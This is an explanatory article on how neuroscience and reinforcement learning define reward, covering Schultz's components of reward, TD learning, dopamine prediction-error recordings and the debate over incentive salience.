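# The Components of Reward in the Brain and the Design of Reward in Reinforcement Learning

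## What "reward" means in animals and in reinforcement learning

In psychology and neuroscience, a reward is anything an animal will learn to get, move towards and choose over other things, such as food, water, a mate or, for people, money or a good joke. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error, a reward is a number the agent receives after each action. The two meanings share a history. Data on how animals learn to predict inspired one of reinforcement learning's main methods, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, according to *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997). In the 1990s, neuroscientists used the same method to explain the firing of cells in monkeys' brains.

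In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Wolfram Schultz (2015) argues that a reward event such as a drop of juice has a sensory, an attentional and a value component. Most artificial agents receive a single number with no components. It is hard to discuss whether this difference matters for the design of agents because "reward" can mean the juice, the number or the value of the juice to a thirsty monkey.

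### Reward in animals

Reward has no receptor of its own, so physics cannot define it in the way it defines the light that eyes respond to or the vibration that ears respond to. Animals see, taste, smell and touch rewarding things, but none of these senses detects that the things are rewarding. Receptors in the gut, liver and brain for glucose, fatty acids or the concentration of the blood come closest, but Schultz notes that they too detect only an ingredient. The ingredient's value depends on the animal's state. Reward therefore has to be defined by behaviour, which means that a thing is a reward if an animal treats it as one.

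Schultz gives reward three functions: learning, approach and choice, and positive emotion. Learning comes in two forms. In Pavlovian (or classical) conditioning, the animal learns without having to do anything. Ivan Pavlov's dog heard a bell, got a sausage, and after enough repetitions salivated at the bell. In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, the reward depends on what the animal does. Edward Thorndike's cat ran around its cage, pressed a lever by accident, got food, and then pressed the lever more and more. Experimenters can separate the two forms by dropping sugar into a rat's box whether or not the rat presses a lever. The rat does not learn to press, though it may well learn to expect sugar in the box.

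Experimenters can measure rewards through approach and choice. Animals move towards rewards, work for them and choose among them, so an experimenter can rank rewards by watching which ones an animal takes. Positive emotion, chiefly pleasure and desire, is much less useful in the laboratory because nobody can measure what a monkey feels. Schultz also doubts that rewards need to produce pleasure. A monkey that gets hundreds of 0.1 ml drops of water in a morning probably does not feel a rush of pleasure at each one, but the water can still drive learning and approach.

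Defining reward by behaviour looks circular, because it says that the cat presses the lever because food is a reward, and that food is a reward because the cat presses the lever. This is only a minor problem as long as experimenters measure one function of reward and use it to predict another. For example, if a monkey reliably picks blackcurrant juice over water, the juice should also train it to press a lever, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

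The genome fixes the value of primary rewards, such as food for a hungry animal, while secondary rewards, such as money, gain their value through experience. The two can be hard to separate. The sight of an apple clearly becomes rewarding because eating follows, but its taste may also be rewarding partly because of learning. Mice without working receptors for sweetness still learn to choose sugar, which suggests that the calories, or the rise in blood sugar, are at least part of the primary reward. Schultz uses the terms differently, which can confuse readers from machine learning. He reserves "primary" for rewards that serve homeostasis or reproduction, holds that animals have to learn most of them, and calls rewards that gain their value through conditioning "higher-order".

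### Reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, at each step an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a reward signal, which is a single number. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. It gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

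The rule that produces those numbers is the reward function. In the robot's case a designer writes it, whereas natural selection did the corresponding job for animals. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy, formally a probability for each action in each state. A good policy is one that earns a large return, which is the total of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

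Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward signal that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

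The value function gives the average return an agent can expect from a given state under a given policy. A second version gives this for a given action in a given state. Reward and value often differ. The robot receives no reward while it recharges, but recharging can be the best action because a full battery lets it collect more cans.

Much of what psychologists call reward is called value in reinforcement learning. A chess program, for example, typically gets a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Capturing the opponent's queen makes a win more likely, so it raises the value function, but the reward for that move is still 0. A psychologist could reasonably call the captured queen a secondary reward, like money. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding captures, because the agent might then find a way to take pieces while losing the game.

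The word "value" also means different things in the two fields. Neuroscientists use "subjective value" for what a reward event is worth to an animal at that moment, which they infer from its choices. In *Neuronal reward mechanisms underlying reinforcement learning*, a lecture for a machine-learning course, Schultz gives the example of a person who has had enough by the third steak, although the meat is the same as before. In reinforcement learning, a value function is a forecast of all the reward still to come. The closest counterpart to the steak's subjective value is probably the reward signal at the moment of eating, and only if the reward function takes hunger into account.

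Textbooks also differ on where the reward signal comes from. In Sutton and Barto's loop, the environment sends it to the agent. But their "environment" includes parts of the animal's own body, and they compare Rₜ to a signal inside the brain rather than an object in the world. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent computes the reward itself by comparing its internal state with its goal. The mathematics of learning is the same under both conventions, and the juice itself is not the reward signal in either.

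### The reward prediction error

An agent needs to estimate returns that lie in the future, and an animal that salivates at a bell has a similar problem. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple learning rule for the animal case in 1972. After each trial, the prediction V that a cue gives rise to changes as follows:

V ← V + α(λ − V)

In this rule, λ is the reward received and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets, reward received minus reward expected, is the simplest form of the reward prediction error.

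Suppose a light comes on, juice worth 1 follows, and α is 0.1. On the first trial V is 0, the error is 1, and V rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9, so V rises by 0.09 to 0.19. Each trial removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after n trials V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ. After ten trials V is about 0.65, and juice on the eleventh trial produces an error of only 0.35. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the eleventh trial, the error is 0 − 0.65 = −0.65, and the prediction falls.

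The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains blocking, an effect that simple pairing cannot explain. A rat first learns that a light fully predicts food. The light is then presented together with a sound, and the rat gets the same food. The rat still treats the light as a sign of food but learns nothing about the sound. In the rule, V is the sum of the predictions from all the cues present. The light has already brought V up to the full value of the food, so the error is 0 and the prediction attached to the sound does not change.

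What the rule lacks is time, because it treats a whole trial as one lump. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, point out that it therefore cannot explain higher-order conditioning, in which a cue gains worth by coming before another cue. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the method that Sutton and Barto introduced, repairs this. It follows from the definition of the return, which one can rewrite as

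Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Taking averages on both sides, the true value of the present state must equal the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A learner's estimates will not satisfy this at first. The amount by which they miss it on a given step is the TD error, the more general form of the reward prediction error:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

In words, δₜ is the reward received, plus the reward now expected, minus the reward expected before. The agent then adds α times δₜ to V(Sₜ). It can do this at every step, without waiting for the final outcome.

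In the juice example, if γ is 1 and the juice comes one step after the light with nothing after it, the error at the juice is 1 − V(light), as before. There is now also an error at the light. If the light comes on at unpredictable moments, the expectation just before it stays at 0, so the error at the light is V(light). After ten trials the errors are 0.65 at the light and 0.35 at the juice. With more training they approach 1 and 0, so the error moves from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it.

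If a tone now comes before the light, the step from tone to light produces an error of 0.65, and the tone's value rises by 0.065 before any juice has arrived. The light is acting as a secondary reward. The formula adds actual reward and newly expected reward, so the size of an error does not show which of the two produced it.

### The first match with dopamine

Dopamine neurons lie mainly in two clusters in the midbrain, and their branches reach the striatum, the frontal cortex and other areas. Around 1990 Ranulfo Romo and Schultz recorded from these neurons while monkeys reached into a covered box. According to Sutton and Barto, many of the neurons fired when the monkey's hand touched a morsel of food but not when it touched a bare wire. In a second task the monkeys could see and hear the food bin open. After some training the neurons stopped responding when the monkeys touched the food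 and responded when the bin opened instead.

Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski (1996) first explicitly linked such recordings to the TD error. A year later Schultz and colleagues described three cases that have become the textbook demonstration. Unexpected juice produced a burst of firing. After several days of training with a light that came before the juice, the burst followed the light, and the juice produced no response. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. For a fully trained animal, the formula gives errors of +1 for unexpected juice, +1 at the light, 0 for expected juice and −1 for missing juice. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed these responses.

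*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes how, when a reward comes late, dopamine neurons fire less at the expected time and more when the reward arrives. This is further evidence that a burst of dopamine corresponds to the prediction error, δ, and not to the reward signal, R. Sutton and Barto therefore distinguish R from δ, which they call the "reinforcement signal", meaning the quantity that drives learning.

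The match between the model and dopamine firing has two weaknesses. First, to reproduce the dip in firing at the right moment, the model needs a separate internal marker for each instant since the light came on, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps such a record. Second, the recordings show that dopamine firing resembles a prediction error, but not whether the brain learns from it. Later experiments provided some evidence that it does. Researchers used flashes of laser light to activate dopamine neurons in rats at the moments when an expected reward failed to arrive, and the rats kept responding when they would otherwise have slowed down.

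Individual dopamine neurons follow the predicted pattern less consistently than their average does. In a more recent rat study, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, the neurons as a group shifted in the predicted direction for both unexpected and missing rewards. But only 13 of the 44 neurons individually changed by a significant amount for unexpected rewards, and only 7 for missing ones. The number for missing rewards may be low partly because a firing rate cannot fall below zero, which leaves less room to measure a decrease than an increase.

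### Five terms to keep apart

| Term | Meaning | In the juice example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward event | The object, stimulus or situation that an animal receives | The drop of juice |
| Reward signal | The number that an agent receives at each step | 1 when the juice arrives, 0 at every other step |
| Reward function | The rule that computes the reward signal from states, actions or the agent's internal condition | "1 for juice, otherwise 0", or a rule that gives less as thirst falls |
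| Subjective value | What the reward event is worth to this animal now, inferred from its choices | High for a thirsty monkey, lower after a morning of drinking |
| Value function | The agent's learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a state or action | About 0.65 for the light after ten trials |

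## Schultz's three components of a reward

The attentional component in Schultz's scheme comes in three kinds, so together with the sensory and value components a full count gives five.

### Sensory properties, salience and value

The sensory component consists of the physical properties that act on an animal's receptors, such as size, shape, colour, position, taste and acidity. In food and drink, it includes carbohydrates, fats, proteins and minerals, which can be measured in a laboratory. These properties let the animal tell juice from water and fruit from a stone. Some rewards are situations or activities, which no single sense detects. For these, Schultz treats the thinking involved in recognising a situation, and the movements that make up an activity, as counterparts of an object's sensory properties.

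The attentional component, or salience, is the event's power to draw attention. It shows in orienting responses, as when a monkey turns its eyes towards something. Salience has three sources:

- Physical salience comes from intensity, as with a loud noise or a bright flash.
- Novelty or surprise salience comes from a mismatch with memory. The event is new, or it happens when the animal did not expect it.
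- Motivational salience comes from importance to the animal, for good or ill. Food has it, and so does a predator.

The value component is the event's subjective value, which its physical properties only partly determine. Schultz illustrates this with a Canaletto painting of the Grand Canal in Venice, in which the far end of the canal sits off-centre, at the golden ratio of the picture's width. Covering the left side until the end of the canal is in the middle makes the picture less beautiful, in Schultz's judgement. Measuring these proportions doesn't explain why a brain should find them attractive.

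A less debatable example is a diet that lacks a single essential amino acid. It stops working as a reward within hours or days, and animals begin to avoid it. The food can look much the same as before, but it is less useful to the body.

Schultz calls the sensory component and physical salience external, because they come from the event itself. The brain generates the other, internal components. Novelty and surprise depend on what the animal remembers, value is the brain's assessment of how useful something is for survival and reproduction, and motivational salience follows from that assessment. Two monkeys that get identical drops of juice receive roughly the same external components, but they can differ in all the internal ones. An experimenter can find out that each monkey prefers blackcurrant to water, but can't directly compare how much the two monkeys value blackcurrant.

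### What each component is for

Schultz argues for the scheme by asking what would go wrong if a component were missing. Without the sensory component, an animal would struggle to tell rewards apart; without the attentional component, it would not give rewards enough priority; and without the value component, it would pursue useless objects. These are arguments about function, not results from experiments that removed one component at a time.

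Schultz holds that, of the three components, only value is what we understand as a reward, and that the sensory and salience components support it. This must be right if the scheme is to distinguish rewards from other things, because every object has sensory properties and many worthless or harmful events are salient.

Schultz's scheme divides a rewarding event into three components, but only value is an amount of reward. When a monkey receives juice, the juice's colour and the surprise of getting it are not extra amounts to add to what the juice is worth. An animal that added them would leave its food for anything bright and new. Colour can still affect value indirectly. Schultz writes that a brain signal for an apple's value should ignore its colour unless the colour tells the animal something about the fruit.

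Salience can affect learning without adding to reward. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the learning rate α is fixed. Schultz describes a variant in which recent surprise sets it:

α = κ|λ − V|

Here λ − V is the prediction error from the recent past, the vertical bars remove its sign, and κ (kappa) is a constant. Suppose κ is 0.4 and two animals both have a prediction error of 0.5 on the present trial. If the first animal's last error was 1, its α is 0.4 and its prediction rises by 0.2. If the second animal's last error was 0.25, its α is 0.1 and its prediction rises by 0.05. The first animal learns four times as fast because it was more surprised last time, but both are learning to predict the same amount of juice.

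### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five events that do not fit the ordinary picture of a reward.

| Event | Physical salience | Novelty or surprise salience | Motivational salience | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, harmless noise | High | High at first, then fades | Low | About zero |
| New picture that predicts nothing | Depends on size and brightness | High at first, then fades | Low | Zero, unless the animal enjoys new pictures |
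| Puff of air in the face | Depends on force | High if unexpected | High | Negative |
| Familiar juice for a sated monkey | Same as for a thirsty monkey | Low | Low | Low or negative |
| Running in a wheel | From the feel and sight of moving | Fades with practice | Depends on value | Positive if the animal keeps coming back |

In one experiment that Schultz describes, monkeys heard sounds of 72 and 90 decibels. People can't tell by listening whether a monkey finds a sound unpleasant, so the researchers used the monkeys' choices to check that neither sound was. Without that check, a stronger reaction to the louder sound could have been due to either its intensity or its unpleasantness.

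Novelty is harder to classify because it appears in the scheme twice. It is a source of salience, but Schultz also lists it among the rewards that have no physical substance, because exploring can lead an animal to new food. Monkeys will work to see changing images, and will even give up liquid for them. The claim that a new picture is "worthless" to a monkey therefore needs testing. The picture is salient if the monkey looks at it, and it also has value if the monkey will give up juice to see another one.

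A puff of air has the same kinds of components as a reward. It draws attention partly because, like juice, it matters to the monkey. An experimenter who measured only attention could not tell the two apart. The puff's value is negative, but that depends on circumstances. Relief from something unpleasant can be rewarding, and a cue can become attractive or aversive depending on its timing relative to the unpleasant event.

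Satiety makes a third steak worth less than the first, and Schultz describes two forms of it. Specific satiety lowers the value of the food an animal has been eating, and general satiety lowers the value of all other foods too. Thirsty monkeys will work for slightly salty water because they need the water more than they mind the salt. As satiety builds over a day of drinking, the salty water loses its reward value and becomes more and more aversive.

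Behaviour does not always show a change in a reward's value immediately. An animal that presses a lever out of habit keeps pressing for a food it no longer values, and stops only after it has experienced the devalued food as the result of pressing. Until then, a value inferred from its presses would be wrong.

Running in a wheel is the most awkward of the five cases. Mice in the wild repeatedly return to running wheels and get nothing for it besides the running, so running meets the behavioural definition of a reward. Because there is no object with sensory properties, Schultz points to the signals from muscles and joints, the touch on the skin and the sight of the moving surroundings. This works, but it makes the division between external and internal components less clear. Schultz's diagram puts enjoyable activities with the sensory component, which is external, while the text lists the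 processes behind enjoyable movements among the internal components.

### The two-component version

In 2016 Schultz published a simpler version with two components, sensory and value. It follows the order in which the brain deals with a reward: the brain detects an object, identifies it and then values it. Salience no longer has a place of its own. Physical salience helps with detection, novelty and surprise salience come from comparing the object with known ones, and motivational salience comes from value. (The evidence that dopamine neurons follow this order belongs to the next section.)

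The two versions agree on what makes something a reward. The later one shows more clearly how the parts depend on one another, since an event must have positive or negative value before it can be motivationally salient. The earlier one is probably more useful for planning an experiment, because it lists salience as something the experimenter has to control. Novelty fits slightly poorly in the two-component version, because it depends on memory and is neither a physical property nor a value.

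In his encyclopedia entry *Reward*, Schultz (2015) keeps three components but calls the third "motivational". Here the term means value, not motivational salience, which is a kind of attention and also applies to punishers.

### Varying value separately

Schultz concludes from this scheme that experiments should vary value independently of the sensory and attentional components. The simplest reward experiment, which compares juice with nothing, does not do this. If a neuron fires only when the monkey gets juice, it could be responding to liquid on the tongue, to something that caught the monkey's attention, or to value. Using larger drops does not solve the problem, because a larger drop is both more valuable and a stronger physical stimulus. It helps to give the monkey the same juice when it is thirsty and again when it is not, which changes the value without changing the liquid.

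That still leaves motivational salience, which rises and falls with the value of a reward. Suppose, for simplicity, that salience equals value without its sign. Two rewards worth 1 and 2 then have saliences of 1 and 2, so no analysis can show whether a neuron's activity tracks value or salience. If the experimenter adds punishers worth −1 and −2, the four values are 2, 1, −1 and −2, but the saliences are 2, 1, 1 and 2. The correlation between value and salience drops from 1 to 0.

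A long dispute about dopamine shows why it matters to separate these components. For more than thirty years, researchers found that 10 to 50 per cent of dopamine neurons fired in response to unpleasant stimuli such as air puffs and shocks, so those neurons seemed to track importance rather than value. Schultz objects that none of these studies had separated the components of the stimuli.

Fiorillo and colleagues separated the unpleasantness of a stimulus from its physical intensity. They measured how unpleasant monkeys found a bitter chemical by mixing it into juice and seeing how much plain juice the monkeys would accept instead. A weak concentration cancelled out 100 microlitres of juice, and one ten times as strong cancelled out 180. The dopamine neurons fired less as the bitterness increased, whereas neurons that followed motivational salience should have fired more. The firing that earlier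 studies attributed to unpleasantness seems to have come mainly from the physical intensity of the stimuli. Schultz accepts that a few dopamine neurons may still respond to unpleasantness itself.

### Liking, wanting and learning

*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) also divides reward into three components: "liking", "wanting" and learning. Berridge and Robinson put the first two words in quotation marks because the processes they mean can happen without conscious feeling.

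"Liking" is the pleasure response to a reward. Berridge and colleagues measure it by facial expressions. Human babies, apes and rats all lick their lips or stick out their tongues at sweet tastes, and gape at bitter ones. When the researchers injected an opioid drug into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum), the rat made two to three times as many "liking" reactions to sugar. Almost everywhere else in the nucleus accumbens, the same drug made rats eat more without increasing "liking".

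"Wanting", which Berridge and Robinson also call incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cues exert on an animal. It differs from ordinary wanting, in which a person has a goal and expectations about what reaching it will bring. When the appearance of a lever signals food, a rat may sniff, nibble and bite the lever as if trying to eat it. People addicted to crack cocaine sometimes scrabble after white granules that they know are not cocaine.

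Learning covers the associations and predictions that connect cues with rewards.

The split between the first two came from an unexpected experimental result. In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure, and Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, write that they thought so too. But rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in their striatum still made normal "liking" faces when a sweet solution entered their mouths, and they could even learn to dislike the taste. Yet they never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord.

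Berridge and Robinson's three terms do not correspond to Schultz's three components, because the components are parts of the rewarding event and the terms name processes in the animal. Incentive salience alone covers two of the components. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes it as turning a sensory representation into something that grabs attention and also motivates approach and consumption. The terms better match the three functions that Schultz gives to reward: learning, approach and choice, and positive emotion. Schultz also suggests this link by equating pleasure with liking and desire with wanting, but equating desire with wanting is misleading. By desire, Schultz means a feeling directed at a known goal, which Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks to exclude.

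### The dispute over incentive salience

Schultz leaves incentive salience out of the scheme for three reasons. The term covers approach but not learning, so it applies to rewards but not to punishers. It conflicts with the evidence that dopamine drives learning. It also dates from a time when researchers thought the first part of the dopamine response signaled attention and did not yet know that the response had distinct parts.

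The historical point does not fit Berridge and Robinson's own account. They introduced the term in 1989 based on how rats behaved without dopamine, not on recordings of dopamine neurons. On punishers, Berridge and colleagues suggest that "wanting" and fear may share some mechanisms. At some sites in the nucleus accumbens, the same intervention produced appetite in a comfortable home environment and fear under bright lights and loud rock music.

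The argument about learning is harder to settle. In some of Schultz's experiments, a first signal indicates which movement will earn juice, but the monkey has to wait for a second signal before it moves. Dopamine neurons respond reliably to the first signal, which suggests that a signal can activate them by predicting reward, even if it doesn't prompt any approach.

Experiments in which rats see a lever appear before each delivery of food provide evidence against the view that the dopamine response is purely a prediction error. Some rats, known as sign-trackers, approach the lever, while others, the goal-trackers, go to the food tray. Both have learned that the lever means food, but it attracts only the sign-trackers, which will also learn a new action just to make it appear. According to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, the dopamine response moves from the food to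 the lever in sign-trackers but stays with the food in goal-trackers. Blocking dopamine disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking. A pure prediction error should have moved to the lever in both groups.

Schultz replies that these studies measured dopamine concentration rather than neuron firing, and used specially bred rats. In *Reward*, Schultz interprets the blocking result to mean that dopamine is necessary for learning about the stimuli that make dopamine neurons fire. That may be right, but it implies that goal-trackers learn to predict food in some other way.

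In one experiment, researchers taught rats that a cue predicts a taste three times as salty as seawater, which rats dislike, and then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium. On the first trials afterwards, before the rats had tasted the salt in their new state, the cue set off the neural activity typical of a "wanted" cue. Berridge and colleagues conclude that "wanting" is separate from learned prediction, because the prediction had not changed. Schultz cites a similar result as an example of the brain updating a value when it needs that value. Both explanations require the brain to combine what it has learned with the present state of the body, so the experiment does not show which is correct.

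Edmund Rolls's theory also provides an argument against separating "wanting" from "liking" at all. In the theory, as *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents it, genes specify certain rewards as goals. The same specification makes an animal work for the goal and produces the emotion when the animal reaches it, so the two did not have to evolve separately. This is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to occur together in normal life, but it doesn't show that one can't occur without the other.

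Berridge (2023) argues that an animal can desire an outcome it remembers as bad and expects to be bad again. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, tested this with a metal rod that gave rats an electric shock at every touch. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated one type of neuron in its amygdala. These rats took 14 to 15 shocks a day for three days, while control rats took about three on the first day and fewer than one on the third. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, the laser rats climbed over it and took about ten shocks in 20 minutes, compared with 1.4 for the controls. The laser rats took only about two shocks on a day without the laser, and more than eleven when it was turned back on.

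To test whether the rats tolerated the shocks only to get the laser, Nguyen and Berridge let them switch it on without any shock. Four rats never did, yet they had touched the rod almost as often as the others. This suggests that the laser alone does not explain why the rats touched the rod, but four rats are weak evidence on their own. The result was similar for the seven rats that ignored the laser in a second group, in which the laser activated amygdala neurons of all types.

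These rats are a problem for Schultz's definition of value. They approached the rod, worked to reach it and kept returning to it, so by the behavioural test it was a reward. But Schultz also describes value as the brain's assessment of usefulness for survival and reproduction, and the rod was useful for neither. One could say that the laser raised the rod's subjective value and that the brain's assessment was wrong. In that case, value means whatever drives approach and choice, and an animal's choices do not show that what it chooses is good for it or that the animal enjoys it.

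## The dopamine response: detection first, value second

Schultz argues that the dopamine response follows the two-component scheme, with detection first and value second. Many dopamine neurons fire a short burst within about a tenth of a second of any noticeable event, such as a drop of juice, a flash of light or a puff of air. Over the next tenth of a second or so, their firing comes to depend on value. It stays high if the event is better than the animal expected and drops below its usual rate if it is worse.

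If this is right, the reward prediction error from the earlier juice experiments is mainly the later part of the response. The early burst is easy to overlook because monkeys recognise a familiar light so quickly that the two parts overlap. Some dopamine neurons show little or no early burst. When the burst occurs, it depends partly on the timing of the event, so it is also a kind of prediction error, about whether anything would happen at that moment.

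Neurons elsewhere in the brain also respond in two stages. When a monkey searches for a target among distractors, neurons in the frontal eye field, which helps direct gaze, at first respond equally to both. Their responses to the target and distractors begin to differ after another 50 to 120 milliseconds (ms). In the amygdala, a response to value follows the first sensory response by 60 to 300 ms.

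### Pulling the two parts apart

In 2010 Nomoto and colleagues slowed the process down by giving monkeys a stimulus that is hard to recognise. Each monkey watched moving dots and judged their direction. On some trials half of the dots moved in the same direction, on others a quarter did, and on the rest the motion was random. Correct answers earned juice, so the probability of juice was 0.99 on the easiest trials, 0.85 on the harder ones and 0.49 on the random ones, where the monkey could only guess.

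When the dots appeared, dopamine neurons fired the same short burst on every kind of trial and then returned to their usual rate. A second, slower rise came at about the time the monkey answered, and it was larger when juice was more likely.

The response to the juice itself provides a check. If the juice is worth 1, its arrival should produce prediction errors of 0.01, 0.15 and 0.51 on the three kinds of trial, and the recorded responses increased in that order. So the monkey's expectation when the juice arrived matched the second rise. The early burst could not have encoded that expectation because it was the same on every trial.

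In a simpler experiment, monkeys unexpectedly received between 0.1 and 1.2 ml of juice. The amount depended on how long the juice flowed, so a monkey could not tell the amount from the first drop. The early burst was the same for all amounts, while the later part grew with the amount (more exactly, with its subjective value, according to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*).

These experiments changed only the value of a reward. Fiorillo, Song and Yun (2013), in *Multiphasic Temporal Dynamics in Responses of Midbrain Dopamine Neurons*, also varied physical intensity, using juice, salt water, a bitter solution, loud sounds and air blown at the nostril. They measured the value of each unpleasant stimulus by how much juice the monkeys would give up to avoid it, as with the bitter chemical described earlier. The air, for example, was worth about −75 microlitres of juice.

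With a number for intensity and another for value, one can describe the firing rate at each moment t after the stimulus as

firing(t) = a(t) + b(t) × intensity + c(t) × value

Here a(t) is a baseline, and b(t) and c(t) measure how strongly firing at time t depends on intensity and on value. Intensity dominated from 40 to 120 ms. Value became dominant between 150 and 250 ms, when juice raised the firing rate and unpleasant or neutral stimuli lowered it.

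The delay is not surprising. Juice, salt water and bitter solution all came through similar tubes after the same valve click, so at first the monkey heard and felt almost the same thing each time. Taste is also slow, so for the first tenth of a second the monkey's brain had very little information about whether the liquid was pleasant.

### What makes the early burst larger

Physical intensity is the simplest influence on the early burst. Of the two harmless sounds described earlier, the 90-decibel one produced a larger burst than the 72-decibel one.

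Novelty also affects the dopamine response. In one experiment, the door of an empty box repeatedly sprang open in front of a monkey. A dopamine neuron responded strongly for the first ten trials, but much less 60 trials later, when the monkey had mostly stopped looking at the box. But a new stimulus produces no burst if it is physically weak.

A less obvious influence is the amount of reward in the surroundings. Kobayashi and Schultz (2014), in *Reward Contexts Extend Dopamine Signals to Unrewarded Stimuli*, showed monkeys a large picture and a small picture that never came with juice. The monkeys had seen both thousands of times, so neither was new. To check that the pictures had no value, the researchers offered the same juice with a picture or with a black screen, and the monkeys had no preference. The researchers then changed how clearly the pictures were separated from the juice. The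 table gives the percentage of dopamine neurons that each event excited, out of 33 neurons in the first row and 31 in the others.

| Arrangement | Juice | Large picture | Small picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice and pictures mixed at random, same background | 91% | 55% | 42% |
| Juice and pictures in separate blocks, same background | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| Separate blocks, a different background for each, no juice spout during pictures | 81% | 23% | 3% |

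The small picture itself was the same in every row. What changed was whether the monkey was in a situation where juice might come.

Resemblance to a reward has a similar effect. Schultz describes an experiment in which monkeys learned that one visual cue predicted a puff of air and another cue predicted a reward. The air-puff cue excited 16 per cent of dopamine neurons when the reward cue was a sound, and 65 per cent when the reward cue was also visual. The likely reason is that a monkey waiting for a visual reward cue briefly takes any visual cue for a possible reward. Unpleasantness cannot explain the difference, because the air puff was equally unpleasant in both versions.

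One way to explain these results is to treat the early burst as a first guess about value. Suppose an event happens at an unpredictable moment, in a place where one event in three is juice worth 1 and the rest are worthless pictures. Before the monkey identifies the event, its best estimate of the value is 1/3, which gives a TD error of +0.33. If the event turns out to be juice, the estimate rises to 1, giving a further error of +0.67. If it is a picture, the estimate falls to 0, giving an error of −0.33. In a block with only pictures, the first guess is 0, so there should be no burst.

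Fiorillo and colleagues interpret their results in a similar way, as a realistic prediction error from a brain that has not yet identified the stimulus. On this view, both parts of the response are prediction errors, and the second uses better information. This explains the result with the small picture well, but it explains less well why the large picture still excited 23 per cent of neurons when no juice was available, or why louder sounds produce larger bursts. To explain those cases, we must either assume that the brain treats intense events as more promising than weak ones, as Schultz suggests, or accept that part of the burst is purely sensory.

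### How the response changes with learning

If the early burst and the value response are distinct, they should change differently as an animal learns. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, tested this by showing two monkeys pictures they had never seen. Each picture was followed by either 0.4 ml or 0.1 ml of juice. The probability of the larger amount was 0.25 for one picture, 0.5 for another and 0.75 for a third, so the average amounts were 0.175, 0.25 and 0.325 ml.

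Firing between 100 and 200 ms after a picture appeared was strong at first and faded as the picture became familiar, whichever picture it was. This happened in 55 of the 70 neurons. Firing between 200 and 600 ms was similar for all three pictures at first, then came to differ according to their value. Across all 70 neurons, this difference was reliable after the monkey had seen each picture six times, but only 26 neurons showed it individually.

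The early burst might still reflect optimism, with a new picture leading the monkey to expect extra juice until it learns otherwise. If so, the burst should affect the prediction error when the juice comes. Lak and colleagues found that the response to juice depended on the amount of juice and on the late response to the picture, but not detectably on the early response. So if the early burst is a guess about value, the brain has dropped that guess by the time the juice arrives two seconds later.

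### Why a fast, unselective response could pay off

Schultz argues that the initial dopamine burst is useful even though it is the same for juice and a slamming door, because it comes before most movements. An animal can start preparing a reaction as soon as it detects something, and cancel it if the object turns out to be worthless. It gains several tens of milliseconds when the object is food, which could matter when other animals want the same food, and loses little when it is not. Schultz also proposes that the burst draws attention to the object and speeds up learning about it.

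The effect on learning may also be small because the positive and negative errors can cancel. In the calculation above, a picture produces an error of +0.33 and then one of −0.33. If the two come close enough together for the brain to add them up, the animal learns nothing false about whatever came before the picture. The cancellation is probably imperfect in real neurons, because a firing rate can rise much further than it can fall.

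All this is an argument about what evolution would favour. A direct test would be to remove the early burst, leave the value response intact, and see whether animals become slower or miss more rewards.

The arrangement may also have a weakness, because it relies on precise timing. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine after neurons release it. Schultz suggests that the dopamine from an early burst could then last into the period when dopamine normally signals value. The rest of the brain would treat a neutral sight or sound as a reward, which might contribute to addiction.

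### A test with sucrose and opioids

Most of this evidence comes from monkeys. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, looked for the same pattern in rats. The rats learned that one tone meant sucrose, a second meant an infusion of the opioid remifentanil, and a third meant nothing. In 21 dopamine neurons, all three tones raised the firing rate between 30 and 180 ms after the tone began. The rate stayed elevated until 500 ms only for the sucrose and remifentanil tones.

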